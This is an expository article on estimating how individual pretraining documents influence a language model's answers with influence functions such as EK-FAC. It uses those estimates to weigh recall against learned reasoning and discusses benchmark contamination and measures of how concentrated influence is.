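# Concentrated and Diffuse Training-Data Influence as Evidence of Retrieval in Language Models

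## What would retrieval and a learned rule each look like in the training data?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Most of its abilities come from pretraining, in which the developer has the network predict each next token in an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the text slightly more probable. Training data attribution is the study of how much particular pieces of that text contribute to a given answer. Researchers rank training texts by their estimated effect on an answer, and some treat the rankings as evidence in an older dispute about whether a model that answers correctly has recalled something or worked something out.

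Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. The model answered Mount Everest, in the Himalayas, at 29,029 feet. They also asked it to calculate (7 − 4) × 7 step by step. It wrote that 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21, and gave 21 as the answer.

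A model can't derive 29,029 from first principles, so some training text must have stated the figure and the model must have stored it in some form. It is less clear how the model does the arithmetic. "7 − 4 = 3" and "3 × 7 = 21" both appear on the web, so the model may have stored each and combined them. Or it may have learned how to clear a bracket, subtract and multiply from many worked sums with other numbers. In a blog post on the same work, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues call combining stored results a poor fit for a subject as structured as arithmetic, but not unthinkable for sums this small.

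"Retrieval" here means recall from the model's weights. In AI, the word usually refers to a system that searches a database or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt, but here the model has no copy of its training text to consult when it answers. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, uses the term "approximate retrieval" because a language model reconstructs a completion word by word from probabilities, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. Such recall can be partial or garbled, and it leaves no log of which training text the model drew on, so researchers have to estimate this.

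### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which extended this kind of analysis to models of up to 52 billion parameters. A query is a prompt paired with the model's reply, here the question about the mountain and the answer about Everest. The reply is called the completion, and researchers try to explain its probability given the prompt. A document is a piece of training text that researchers score as a unit. Ruis and colleagues use documents of 512 tokens, so a long web page counts as several.

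A document's influence on a completion is how much the completion's log-probability would change if the document were added to the training data or removed from it. A page that gives Everest's height presumably has positive influence on the Everest completion. A page that says Mauna Kea is the tallest mountain when measured from its base presumably has negative influence, because training on it makes "Everest" a little less likely.

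Influence is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A completion with probability p carries −ln p nats, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 1/2 and about 4.6 for 1/100. An influence of 1 means that the document multiplies the completion's probability by e, roughly 2.7. Long completions usually carry more nats than short ones, which would make raw scores hard to compare, so Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the number of nats in its completion. For example, a document with an influence of 0.2 on a 20-nat completion scores 0.01 per nat.

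The direct way to measure a document's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again from the start on everything except that document. Suppose the Everest completion has a log-probability of −4.0 under the original model and −4.5 after retraining without one page. The influence of that page is 0.5 nats, which means its presence raised the probability from about 1.1% to about 1.8%. Doing this for millions of documents would take millions of pretraining runs, so researchers use influence functions, formulas that estimate the result without retraining.

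### Two poles, three claims

Ruis and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, the model answers by retrieval, so a limited set of documents containing the information it needs contributes a great deal and most others hardly matter. At the other, the model draws on a broad range of documents with a more abstract relation to the question. Each of these documents contributes little to the answer and has a similar influence on many different questions. They propose that generalisable reasoning should look like the second extreme.

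As a picture this is appealing. Only a handful of pages give the opening year of a particular library, and they are no help with any other library. Any page that works through the slope of a line might help a bit with every slope. But the picture runs together three claims that need not hold together:

1. Size: how much a single document contributes to the completion, per nat.
2. Spread: what share of the total influence sits with the top documents, and what share with the long remainder.
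3. Sharing: whether the documents that matter for one question also matter for other questions of the same kind.

Documents can each contribute less to an answer without their influence being more evenly spread. In their blog post, Ruis and colleagues ask about sharing separately but combine size and spread into a single question, as if smaller contributions must also be more evenly distributed. Take two answers, A and B, and a thousand documents. For A, ten documents contribute 0.1 nats each and the other 990 contribute 1 nat in total. For B, ten documents contribute 0.015 nats each and the other 990 contribute 0.05 nats in total. B's biggest contributions are nearly seven times smaller than A's, which suggests a learned rule. But B's top ten documents hold three quarters of its total influence, compared with half for A, which suggests retrieval.

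This also happens in real rankings. In the larger of their two models, Ruis and colleagues found smaller contributions for reasoning questions and a slightly more top-heavy distribution. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) summarised the results of Grosse and colleagues by saying that a small fraction of the training data makes up most of the influence, and that the influence is still diffuse. These statements are compatible because the first is about spread, while the evidence for the second is about size. No single training sequence had an influence anywhere near the information content of a typical sentence.

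Influence may or may not be shared across questions, regardless of its size or concentration. One much-copied tutorial could be the largest influence on a model's answers to every slope question, so its influence would be large, concentrated and shared. Naming the capital of France is a plain case of recall, but the fact appears on so many pages that each probably has almost no influence, and few of those pages would help with the capital of Peru. The influence in this case is therefore probably small, diffuse and unshared.

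### Accounts between the poles

A model could mix recall with rule-following, and even rule-following involves some recall. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* that someone adding 42 + 57 digit by digit still has to know that 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9. They call such items "unit rules", and they count a model as rule-based if the unit rules it needs are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. By that standard, remembering that 3 × 7 = 21 is part of following the rules of arithmetic. A document containing "3 × 7 = 21" could therefore rank high in influence for (7 − 4) × 7 even if the model did not retrieve the answer to the whole question.

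Hu and colleagues contrast rule-based reasoning with case-based reasoning, in which a model answers 42 + 57 with the help of sums near it. By their definition, removing the similar cases from training lowers a case-based model's accuracy on the question but not a rule-based model's. They say explicitly that they do not mean a literal lookup in a database. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related idea, that some outputs are combinations of nearby training documents, weighted by similarity.

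None of these papers derives an influence ranking from its account, so the predictions have to come from reasoning about the mechanism. If a model answers from similar cases, the pattern should fall between those expected from retrieval and from a learned rule. Influence should be fairly concentrated on training examples similar to the question, though no single example need be decisive. The less similar two questions are, the fewer influential documents they should share. For example, 42 + 57 and 43 + 57 would draw on nearly the same documents, while 42 + 57 and 8 + 3 would draw on different ones.

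Another account is that the model fills in remembered templates. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Mind*, divide the tokens of an answer into a template, which stays nearly fixed across all questions of a task, and content, which changes with the question. In a puzzle about counting rabbits and chickens, "we have two" is followed by "equations" whatever the numbers are. The template contains blanks with descriptions attached, and the model fills them mostly by copying the right item from the question. Yang and colleagues use templates to explain how a model can learn to answer despite the number of possible token sequences. A vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ sequences of five tokens, while GPT-3 has roughly 10¹¹ parameters, so no model could learn separately what follows each sequence. If answers follow templates, the amount to learn grows only with the number of tasks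 and the length of the answers. They concede that translation and chat do not fit this structure.

If the model fills in templates, sharing should be strong, since any text with the right template supports every question of the task. Size and spread would depend on how common the template is. So strong sharing, the most distinctive sign of a learned rule, would not by itself distinguish a rule from a template. But a template would not supply every part of an answer such as the (7 − 4) × 7 completion. There, "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses" is part of the template, and the model can copy the 7 and the 4 from the question. The 3 and the 21 appear nowhere in the question, so they have to come from recall, a rule or both.

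ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) treats the procedure itself as the stored item. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs. The prompt selects one, and the model runs it on the input. If that is right, retrieval and rule use partly overlap, because the model retrieves the rule. For a familiar task, the influence pattern should then look just like the one expected from a learned rule. ARC Prize exempted o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, from this description, arguing that o3 recombines such programs while it works on a problem. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) shares the view that standard language models are approximate retrievers, and similarly treats o3's predecessor, o1, as an attempt to move towards approximate reasoning.

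A model's mechanism may be hardest to infer from influence when the model combines many heuristics. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the internals of several models to see how they do sums such as 226 − 68, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". One unit in the network responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Other units respond to other patterns in the numbers. No single unit computes 158, but the units' combined effects make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that this is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

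A model would presumably learn a heuristic like that from a very large number of sums, so each document should contribute little and the total influence should be diffuse. Sharing would be uneven, because 300 − 140 falls in the same range and should help, while 12 − 5 should not. A bag of heuristics would therefore look like a learned rule in the size and spread of its influence, and only a close look at which questions share which documents might distinguish the two.

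### Why look in the training data at all?

The traditional way to tell recall from generalisation is to keep some questions out of training and test the model on them. If it gets them right, it cannot have memorised the answers. This works as long as the questions can be kept out. Ruis and colleagues say that this is no longer reasonably possible for large language models, and give this as their reason for studying the pretraining data. Pretraining corpora run to trillions of tokens and include nearly all the text developers can find. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls it "nearly inevitable" that these corpora will include benchmark questions, and warns that filters become less adequate at finding them as the corpora grow.

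*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests in which four public base models (models after pretraining, before they become assistants) could keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write further test questions that appeared nowhere in its input, along with their answers. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark with their reference solutions, in one case including the misspelling "examble". Marking every leaked question wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points on the same adjustment, so the problem varies a great deal between models. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model that has memorised a question might well have been able to solve it anyway.

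Semantic duplicates, training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, are harder to recognise than verbatim leaks. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for them in part of the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. No single standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had confirmed.

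Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half, for which they had added no duplicates, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed at around 28%, but this is weak evidence that the gains don't transfer, because the model was close to chance there to begin with. With MBPP, the gains did carry over to a related benchmark. Still, the MuSR result weakens the usual fallback of checking that a model also does well on questions it has not seen. A model can do well on those because it has trained on reworded versions of other questions from the same benchmark, which they call "shallow generalization".

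Even if the answer was in the training data, the model may not have relied on it. "7 − 4 = 3" is surely in any web-scale corpus, but a model might still subtract to get the answer. Grosse and colleagues note that any particular output is consistent with many pathways, from simple memorisation to creative problem solving, so they ask instead how the output would change if the training set were different.

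## How is a ranking of millions of documents computed?

Influence functions replace leave-one-out retraining and require only the finished model and some calculus. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s to measure how much a single observation changes an estimate, and the version for language models starts from the same derivation.

### From one extra document to a formula

Let θ be the model's weights, and let L(x, θ) be the loss on document x, which is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the document's text. Training adjusts the weights to minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N documents. Assume for now that it reaches the minimum.

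Giving document x a little extra weight ε changes the quantity to minimise to J(θ) + εL(x, θ). Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of x, and setting it to −1/N to deleting x. The model weights that minimise this quantity depend on ε, so we write them as θ(ε).

1. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. So ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(x, θ(ε)) = 0, where ∇ (the gradient) collects the slopes with respect to every weight.
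2. Differentiate that equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is H · dθ/dε + ∇L(x, θ) = 0. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the average loss curves. Solving for the change in the weights gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ).
3. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the gradient of f times the change in the weights:

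df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Multiplying by 1/N gives the estimated effect of one more copy of the document, and multiplying by −1/N gives the effect of removing it.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(x, θ) is the direction in which the document's loss rises fastest, and the minus sign turns it into the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts that push for the rest of the training data. It shrinks the push in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving the weights that way would quickly raise the loss on other documents, and it enlarges the push in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. ∇f(θ) is the direction that raises the completion's log-probability fastest, so a document has a large positive influence if its adjusted push points that way.

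### The mean of 2, 4 and 9

The same calculation works for a model with a single weight θ, three documents (the numbers 2, 4 and 9) and a loss of ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 5. For the 9, the gradient of the loss is θ − 9 = −4. The second derivative of J is 1, so dθ/dε = 4. Deleting the 9 means setting ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ changes by −1.33. The true change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

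The estimate is too small because H is computed from all three numbers, including the 9. Removing the 9 leaves only two numbers to constrain θ, so θ moves further than the estimate predicts. In general, removing a data point x from a set of N changes the mean by (mean − x)/(N − 1), while the estimate is (mean − x)/N. The estimate is therefore two thirds of the true change with three data points and 99.9% of it with a thousand. When a point is added, the estimate is too large. Adding a second 9 raises the mean by 1, but the formula predicts 1.33.

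To rank the documents by their influence on the completion 7, we use f(θ) = −½(7 − θ)², which is the completion's log-probability, up to a constant, under a bell curve centred on θ. At θ = 5 the slope of f is 2, so the 9 has an influence of 2 × 4 = 8 per unit of ε, the 4 has −2 and the 2 has −6. These influences sum to zero, as they always do at an exact minimum, because the gradients of all the training documents cancel there. A document's share of the "total influence" therefore has to mean its share of the sum of the positive influences.

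A large corpus does not guarantee that the gap between estimate and truth vanishes. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, warn that influence functions are often imprecise, and tend to underestimate the effect of removals, when a model has about as many parameters as training samples or more. The mean has only one parameter, so every new number reduces the influence of the others. In a model with billions of weights, a single document may almost entirely determine some directions in weight space, and that document is then like the 9, however large the corpus. The only page that states some obscure fact is a likely example. If so, the formula presumably understates influence most where retrieval from a few documents is most likely.

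### What breaks in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that there is only one, but neither is true of a language model. Developers stop training before the loss has stopped falling, to save money and avoid overfitting, so the slope in step 1 isn't zero. With billions of weights, the weights can also move in some directions without changing the training loss at all. The curvature along these directions is zero, so computing H⁻¹ would require dividing by zero. Along other directions the curvature can be negative, which would reverse the sign of a document's push. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

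Researchers replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights. The usual training loss curves upwards as a function of the outputs, so G has no negative curvature. They also add a small damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction to avoid dividing by zero. The formula becomes −∇f(θ)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(x, θ), where I is the identity matrix.

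This might look like a fudge, but Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the repaired formula estimates something well defined. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. In place of the original training objective, it minimises the sum of three terms:

- the average, over the training data, of the Bregman divergence between the network's new outputs and those of the finished model;
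- ε times the loss on document x, as before;
- λ/2 times the squared distance between the new weights and the finished model's weights.

The Bregman divergence is the loss at the new outputs minus the value predicted by a straight-line extrapolation from the old outputs. It is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs stay the same. For the usual loss, minimising it is equivalent to training with the finished model's own predictions as the labels. When ε is zero, it is therefore best to leave the weights unchanged, even if training stopped early. The slope there is zero by construction, so the three steps of the derivation are valid. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped formula as the exact influence on a different object, not as an approximation to the influence on the original one.

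Bae and colleagues tested how different that object is from retraining. They trained several networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and in each experiment measured the effect of deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time. The figures below are rank correlations with the influence estimates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
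|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With so few deletions the individual numbers must be noisy, but the first column is hard to distinguish from chance. The last column is much better, though for LeNet the order agrees only loosely even where the sizes agree well (their ordinary correlation was 0.93). Bae and colleagues trace most of the mismatch with retraining to three differences between what the two methods compute. Influence functions start from the finished weights, damping keeps the answer near those weights, and the formula leaves out the effect of training for longer. The third difference mattered most in a small two-layer language model. They argue that leaving out the effect of longer training is an advantage, since anyone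 who wants to know what one example did isn't interested in it.

That defence is fair, but it limits what a ranking can show about retrieval. The ranking describes how the finished model would respond if a document counted slightly more or less in training, not how a model trained without that document would answer. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss the formation of complex circuits, such as induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time. A document could have helped a model learn a rule early in training and still have little influence by this measure, because thousands of later documents would keep the rule in place.

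### EK-FAC, step by step

For a model with 7 billion weights, G has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. The traditional workaround is LiSSA, an algorithm that approaches the answer by repeated corrections. Each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, thousands are often needed, and the process restarts for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds a compact approximation of G once per model. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, for example, has 4 million weights.

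1. Treat the layers as independent. G then falls apart into one block per layer, but the block for this layer still has 16 trillion entries.
2. Split the block into two factors. At any one token, the gradient for the layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If the inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, two small matrices describe the whole block: a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix A for the inputs and a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix S for the output gradients. Together they have 17 million entries.
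3. Estimate A and S by running a sample of training text through the model. For the gradients, researchers draw each "correct" next token from the model's own predictions and ignore the one in the text, because only then does the average match G.
4. Find the axes. The eigenvectors of A and S together define 4 million perpendicular axes, and the approximate curvature along one doesn't interact with the curvature along the others.
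5. Correct the curvature along each axis. An older method, K-FAC, multiplies an eigenvalue of A by an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC measures the average squared gradient along each axis directly, which needs only 4 million numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, this also repairs some of the damage from step 3, where A and S treat the tokens of a document as unrelated.
6. Damp and divide. To multiply a gradient by (G + λI)⁻¹, express it along the axes, divide each component by its curvature plus λ, and convert back.

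Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. If the average curvature is 1, undamped division multiplies a component with curvature 0.001 by 1,000, but damped division multiplies it by only about 10. Low-curvature directions are those that few training documents constrain, and rare facts presumably lie along some of them. A larger λ could then make the few documents behind such a fact look less influential than they are.

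Estimating the curvature takes a lot of data and memory. Ruis and colleagues used 100,000 documents spread evenly over pretraining, and estimated more than 300 billion numbers to describe the curvature of their two models. For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two blocks each to save memory, which slightly reduced accuracy in tests on a smaller model.

### One pass over the documents

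Once researchers have estimated the curvature, they can adjust the query's gradient by (G + λI)⁻¹ once and take the dot product of the result with each document's gradient. This takes far less computation than adjusting every document's gradient. Computing the document gradients for a whole corpus still takes about as much computation as pretraining the model, and a naive approach would repeat that work for every query. Grosse and colleagues, and later Ruis and colleagues, used several shortcuts to reduce the computation.

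The first is to ignore part of the model. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Both teams compute influence through the MLP layers only, because these hold most of the weights and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that MLP layers contribute proportionally more to influence estimates than attention layers do (*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*). Still, Grosse and colleagues say that they probably miss some patterns by leaving out attention layers. The omission isn't neutral for a comparison between recall and rules, because it keeps the layers where researchers expect to find facts and drops the ones that copy and combine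 information across tokens.

Query batching is the second shortcut. A document's gradient is the same whatever the query, so one pass over the documents can serve many queries, provided that all the query gradients fit in memory. Each query gradient is as large as the part of the model under study, so Grosse and colleagues store a rank-32 approximation, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. For the layer with 4 million weights, this leaves 160,000 numbers. They found the error negligible and could hold hundreds of queries at once. Ruis and colleagues used a faster, approximate version of the compression and could fit about 80 questions.

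Even with batching, nobody scans the whole corpus. Ruis and colleagues ranked a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, drawn from every stage of pretraining. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their results. From a corpus of 2.5 trillion tokens, a sample the size of Ruis and colleagues' would contain one document in a thousand. If ten pages in that corpus state some fact, the chance that any of them is in the sample is about 1%. A ranking can therefore look diffuse for a fact because the few documents that mattered were not in the sample. Text on how to compute a slope, by contrast, is common enough to appear in any sample.

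Pre-filtering avoids this by first searching the whole corpus for likely candidates. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues used a variant of BM25, a standard search formula, to pick 10,000 sequences per query. Each word that a sequence shares with the query adds to the sequence's score, and rare words add more. For example, if "Everest" appeared in ten of 10 million documents, it would add 13.8, while a word found in half of them would add 0.7.

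A filter that selects for shared words is a problem for a study of retrieval, because it will keep pages that state the answer and discard pages that teach the method with other words and numbers. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the filter "significantly biases the results", and that when two queries have different influential documents, the cause may be the filter and not the model. They estimated that for most queries a scan of about 5 million unfiltered sequences would find as many highly influential ones as the filter did, so they could largely do without it. Bao and colleagues instead filter by similarity of meaning, which should catch paraphrases but may still lose documents with a more abstract connection. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) read the earlier literature as showing that neither shared words nor similar meaning alone typically predicts influence.

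Another approximation concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The replies people want to explain usually come from a fine-tuned model. Ruis and colleagues took the query gradients from the fine-tuned models but the document gradients and curvature from the base models, in effect assuming that the curvature of fine-tuning makes no difference. Bao and colleagues add a second curvature term for the fine-tuning stage, which did better than the single-stage formula on their test of tracing facts to documents.

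### How well does EK-FAC match its target?

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function rather than against retraining, which would have taken too much compute and which Bae and colleagues argue is the wrong comparison. They began with two-layer perceptrons on two regression datasets and two image datasets, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. These networks were small enough to compute the response accurately. For each of ten test examples, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples and correlated the estimates with the response.

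They then did the same for a language model with 810 million parameters and five queries, including one about inflation and one about the Canadian prime minister. For this model they could only approximate the response, by training for many steps. In every test, EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, and both beat the plain dot product of gradients, which leaves out curvature. EK-FAC also took far less time than LiSSA when there were several queries.

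Grosse and colleagues used both EK-FAC and the dot product to rank 100,000 sequences for the completion "the Consumer Price Index", which followed a prompt about how inflation is often measured. The top result from EK-FAC was an article on pensions which says that inflation is measured by the Consumer Price Index, while the top result from the dot product was a glossary of used-car terms, such as airbag deployment and hail damage.

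These results are good evidence that the curvature matters and that EK-FAC is a reasonable approximation to it. They are weaker evidence about the top of a ranking, because a correlation over 500 random examples mostly reflects ordinary documents, while researchers are interested in the few hundred most extreme out of millions. The largest model in the test was also one sixty-fourth the size of the largest one Grosse and colleagues later studied. They say they did not examine whether the response function captures the aspects of training that people care about.

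### Dividing by the size of the gradient

A document can score highly because its gradient aligns with the adjusted query gradient or because its gradient is large. Text that a model predicts badly tends to produce large gradients, whatever it is about. Suppose the adjusted query gradient has length 1, and document A's gradient has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it (1 would be perfect alignment). A scores 1.0. Document B, with length 1 and similarity 0.8, scores 0.8, so A ranks first. Dividing each score by the length of the document's gradient gives A 0.1 and B 0.8, so B ranks first.

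Quirke and colleagues single out this kind of normalisation among the heuristics researchers have proposed for improving influence functions. It can remove irrelevant documents that would otherwise rank near the top for many queries. But the normalised score no longer estimates the change in log-probability, so it can't be interpreted in nats, and it makes little sense to add such scores up to find a share of total influence. Without normalisation, two unrelated questions may also share documents at the extremes of their rankings only because those documents have large gradients.

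The per-nat scores of Ruis and colleagues don't have this effect, because dividing every score for a query by the same number doesn't change the order of the documents.

Grosse and colleagues also filtered the top-ranked sequences they showed. When nearly all of a sequence's influence came from a handful of tokens, the sequence often looked irrelevant to the query, so they marked such sequences as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked sequence they hadn't marked. They don't know whether the marked sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence.

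### Cheaper methods and the tools of 2026

Gradient similarity methods need the least computation of the gradient methods. They compare the gradients of the query and document directly, by dot product or cosine, without adjusting for curvature. TracIn does this at several snapshots saved during training, so it partly accounts for when the model learned something. TRAK uses random projection to shrink each gradient to a much shorter vector, which makes it practical to store and compare very many of them. Grosse and colleagues doubted that such compression would suit influence functions, because adjusting for curvature makes most directions about equally important, so few can be safely dropped. TrackStar nevertheless combines compression with a curvature estimate and normalisation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the curvature by estimating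 how losses vary together near the trained weights, and reports that this scales to billions of parameters.

Until recently, anyone wanting to run these methods on a large model had to build much of the software. Of the open-source tools that Quirke and colleagues review, dattri covers the widest range of methods but has benchmarks only up to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Kronfluence provides EK-FAC for models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI released Bergson with their 2026 paper. It supports models with billions of parameters spread over several machines, and they timed its gradient collection on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Users can store compressed gradients on disk and search them for each new query, or score each document as Bergson processes it and keep only the scores, which doesn't require compressing the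 gradients.

EK-FAC remains a common choice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to rank fine-tuning examples for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. However, deleting the selected examples or giving them more weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

Bergson also includes MAGIC, a more exact method that differentiates through the entire training run. On a small fine-tuned model, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.26 for EK-FAC. Quirke and colleagues suggest it for work where the precise order of the influential examples matters. But MAGIC needs the intermediate states of training, and only the final weights are available for open models such as Llama and Qwen. Outside researchers can use MAGIC on their own fine-tuning runs of these models, but they must rely on methods that work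 from the final weights to study what the models learned from pretraining.

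## How concentrated is influence, and by which measure?

A scan of five million documents produces five million influence scores for each question. Researchers summarize these scores in one or two numbers, which they use to call the influence concentrated or diffuse. They can choose from several measures, which don't always lead to the same conclusion.

### Five measures and two queries

Influence per nat measures how much an answer depends on a single document, whether the answer is short or long. But it becomes erratic when the model is nearly certain of its completion. A completion with 99% probability carries only 0.01 nats, so a document with an influence of 0.001 scores 0.1 per nat.

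Four other measures describe how the influence is distributed, regardless of its size, so dividing every score for a query by the same number does not change them.

- The top-k share is the percentage of the total positive influence that the top k percent of documents hold.
- The tail exponent describes how quickly influence falls from one document to the next at the top of the ranking.
- The effective number of documents is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is document i's share of the total positive influence. If 50 documents have equal shares and the rest have none, it is exactly 50. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, and economists use it to count competing firms.
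- The ratio of the largest influence to the second largest is high when one document stands out from all the others. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, call it the Top-1 Influence Margin.

Suppose we score 1,000 documents for each of two queries. For query A, ten documents score 0.02 per nat and the other 990 score 0.002. For query B, ten documents score 0.005 and the other 990 score 0.0001.

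| Measure | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest influence per nat | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Total positive influence per nat | 2.18 | 0.149 |
| Share held by the top 1% | 9% | 34% |
| Effective number of documents | about 597 | about 85 |
| Largest divided by second largest | 1 | 1 |

B depends a quarter as much as A on each of the top ten documents and a twentieth as much on each of the rest. Yet B is much more concentrated by both the top 1% share and the effective number. A share is a ratio, so it rises when the top documents gain influence and also when the others lose it. B's share is high because the other documents have so little influence, so it doesn't show that the model depended heavily on a few documents.

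The ratio of the largest score to the second largest can't distinguish the two queries, because the top ten documents are tied in both. It is sensitive only to a single outlier. If one of B's top ten documents scored 0.04 instead of 0.005, the ratio would rise from 1 to 8. The effective number would fall from 85 to about 18, because squaring the shares gives large ones extra weight, while the top 1% share would rise only from 34% to 46%.

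### How to read a power law

The tail exponent comes from plotting the documents' influence against their rank, with both axes logarithmic. If the points lie on a straight line with slope −s, the document at rank r has an influence proportional to 1/rˢ, which is a power law. With s = 1, the second document has half the influence of the first and the 100th has a hundredth. With s = 0.35, the second has 78% and the 100th has 20%. A steeper line therefore means that influence is more concentrated, with a heavier tail in which a few scores are much larger than the rest.

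Grosse and colleagues plot the same information with the axes swapped, putting influence on the horizontal axis and the fraction of sequences with at least that much influence on the vertical axis. This turns a slope of −s into −1/s, so a steeper line on their plot means a lighter tail and less concentration. A third convention uses the density of scores around each value, which falls with an exponent of 1 + 1/s. A ranking with a slope of −0.5 has an exponent of 2 by the fraction convention and 3 by the density convention.

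Grosse and colleagues don't make clear which convention they use for their exponent, α. In the distribution function they print, α is the exponent of the fraction of scores above a given value. But they also write that the nth moment, the average of the scores raised to the nth power, is infinite when α is less than n + 1. That rule is correct if α is the exponent of the density, but under the printed function the nth moment is infinite only when α is n or less. The difference matters for their conclusion that three of their queries, with α between 2.1 and 2.57, have an infinite standard deviation, which is true under the density convention and false under the printed one. They also require α to be greater than 1, which only the density convention needs, so the error is probably in the printed function.

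The two readings give quite different slopes for influence against rank:

| Query | α | Slope if the printed function is right | Slope if the statement about moments is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer version of a query on making paperclips | 2.10 | −0.48 | −0.91 |
| An AI asked to consent to being shut down | 2.28 | −0.44 | −0.78 |
| What water is composed of | 2.57 | −0.39 | −0.64 |

If 500 documents lay exactly on such a line, the top five would hold about 7% of the total influence at the paperclip query's slope of −0.48, and about 27% at a slope of −0.91.

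Ruis and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by fitting a line to influence against rank for the top 500 documents of each query. The average slopes for their groups of questions run from −0.32 to −0.38, slightly steeper for reasoning than for facts in the larger model. At these slopes, the top five documents account for only 4 or 5% of the influence of the top 500. The heaviest tails that Grosse and colleagues found are only a little steeper if the printed function is right, but far more concentrated than is typical of the later study if the statement about moments is right.

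An infinite standard deviation means that the measured spread tends to keep growing as researchers scan more documents, even though every real score is finite. Each larger scan turns up a few scores that outweigh the earlier ones. For the same reason, the largest measured score depends on how much of the corpus researchers have searched. On a line with slope −s, a corpus 100 times the size of the scan should have a largest score about 100ˢ times as high, which is 9 times for a slope of −0.48 and 66 times for −0.91. The line must bend eventually, since no document can raise the completion's log-probability above zero.

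### The first large measurement

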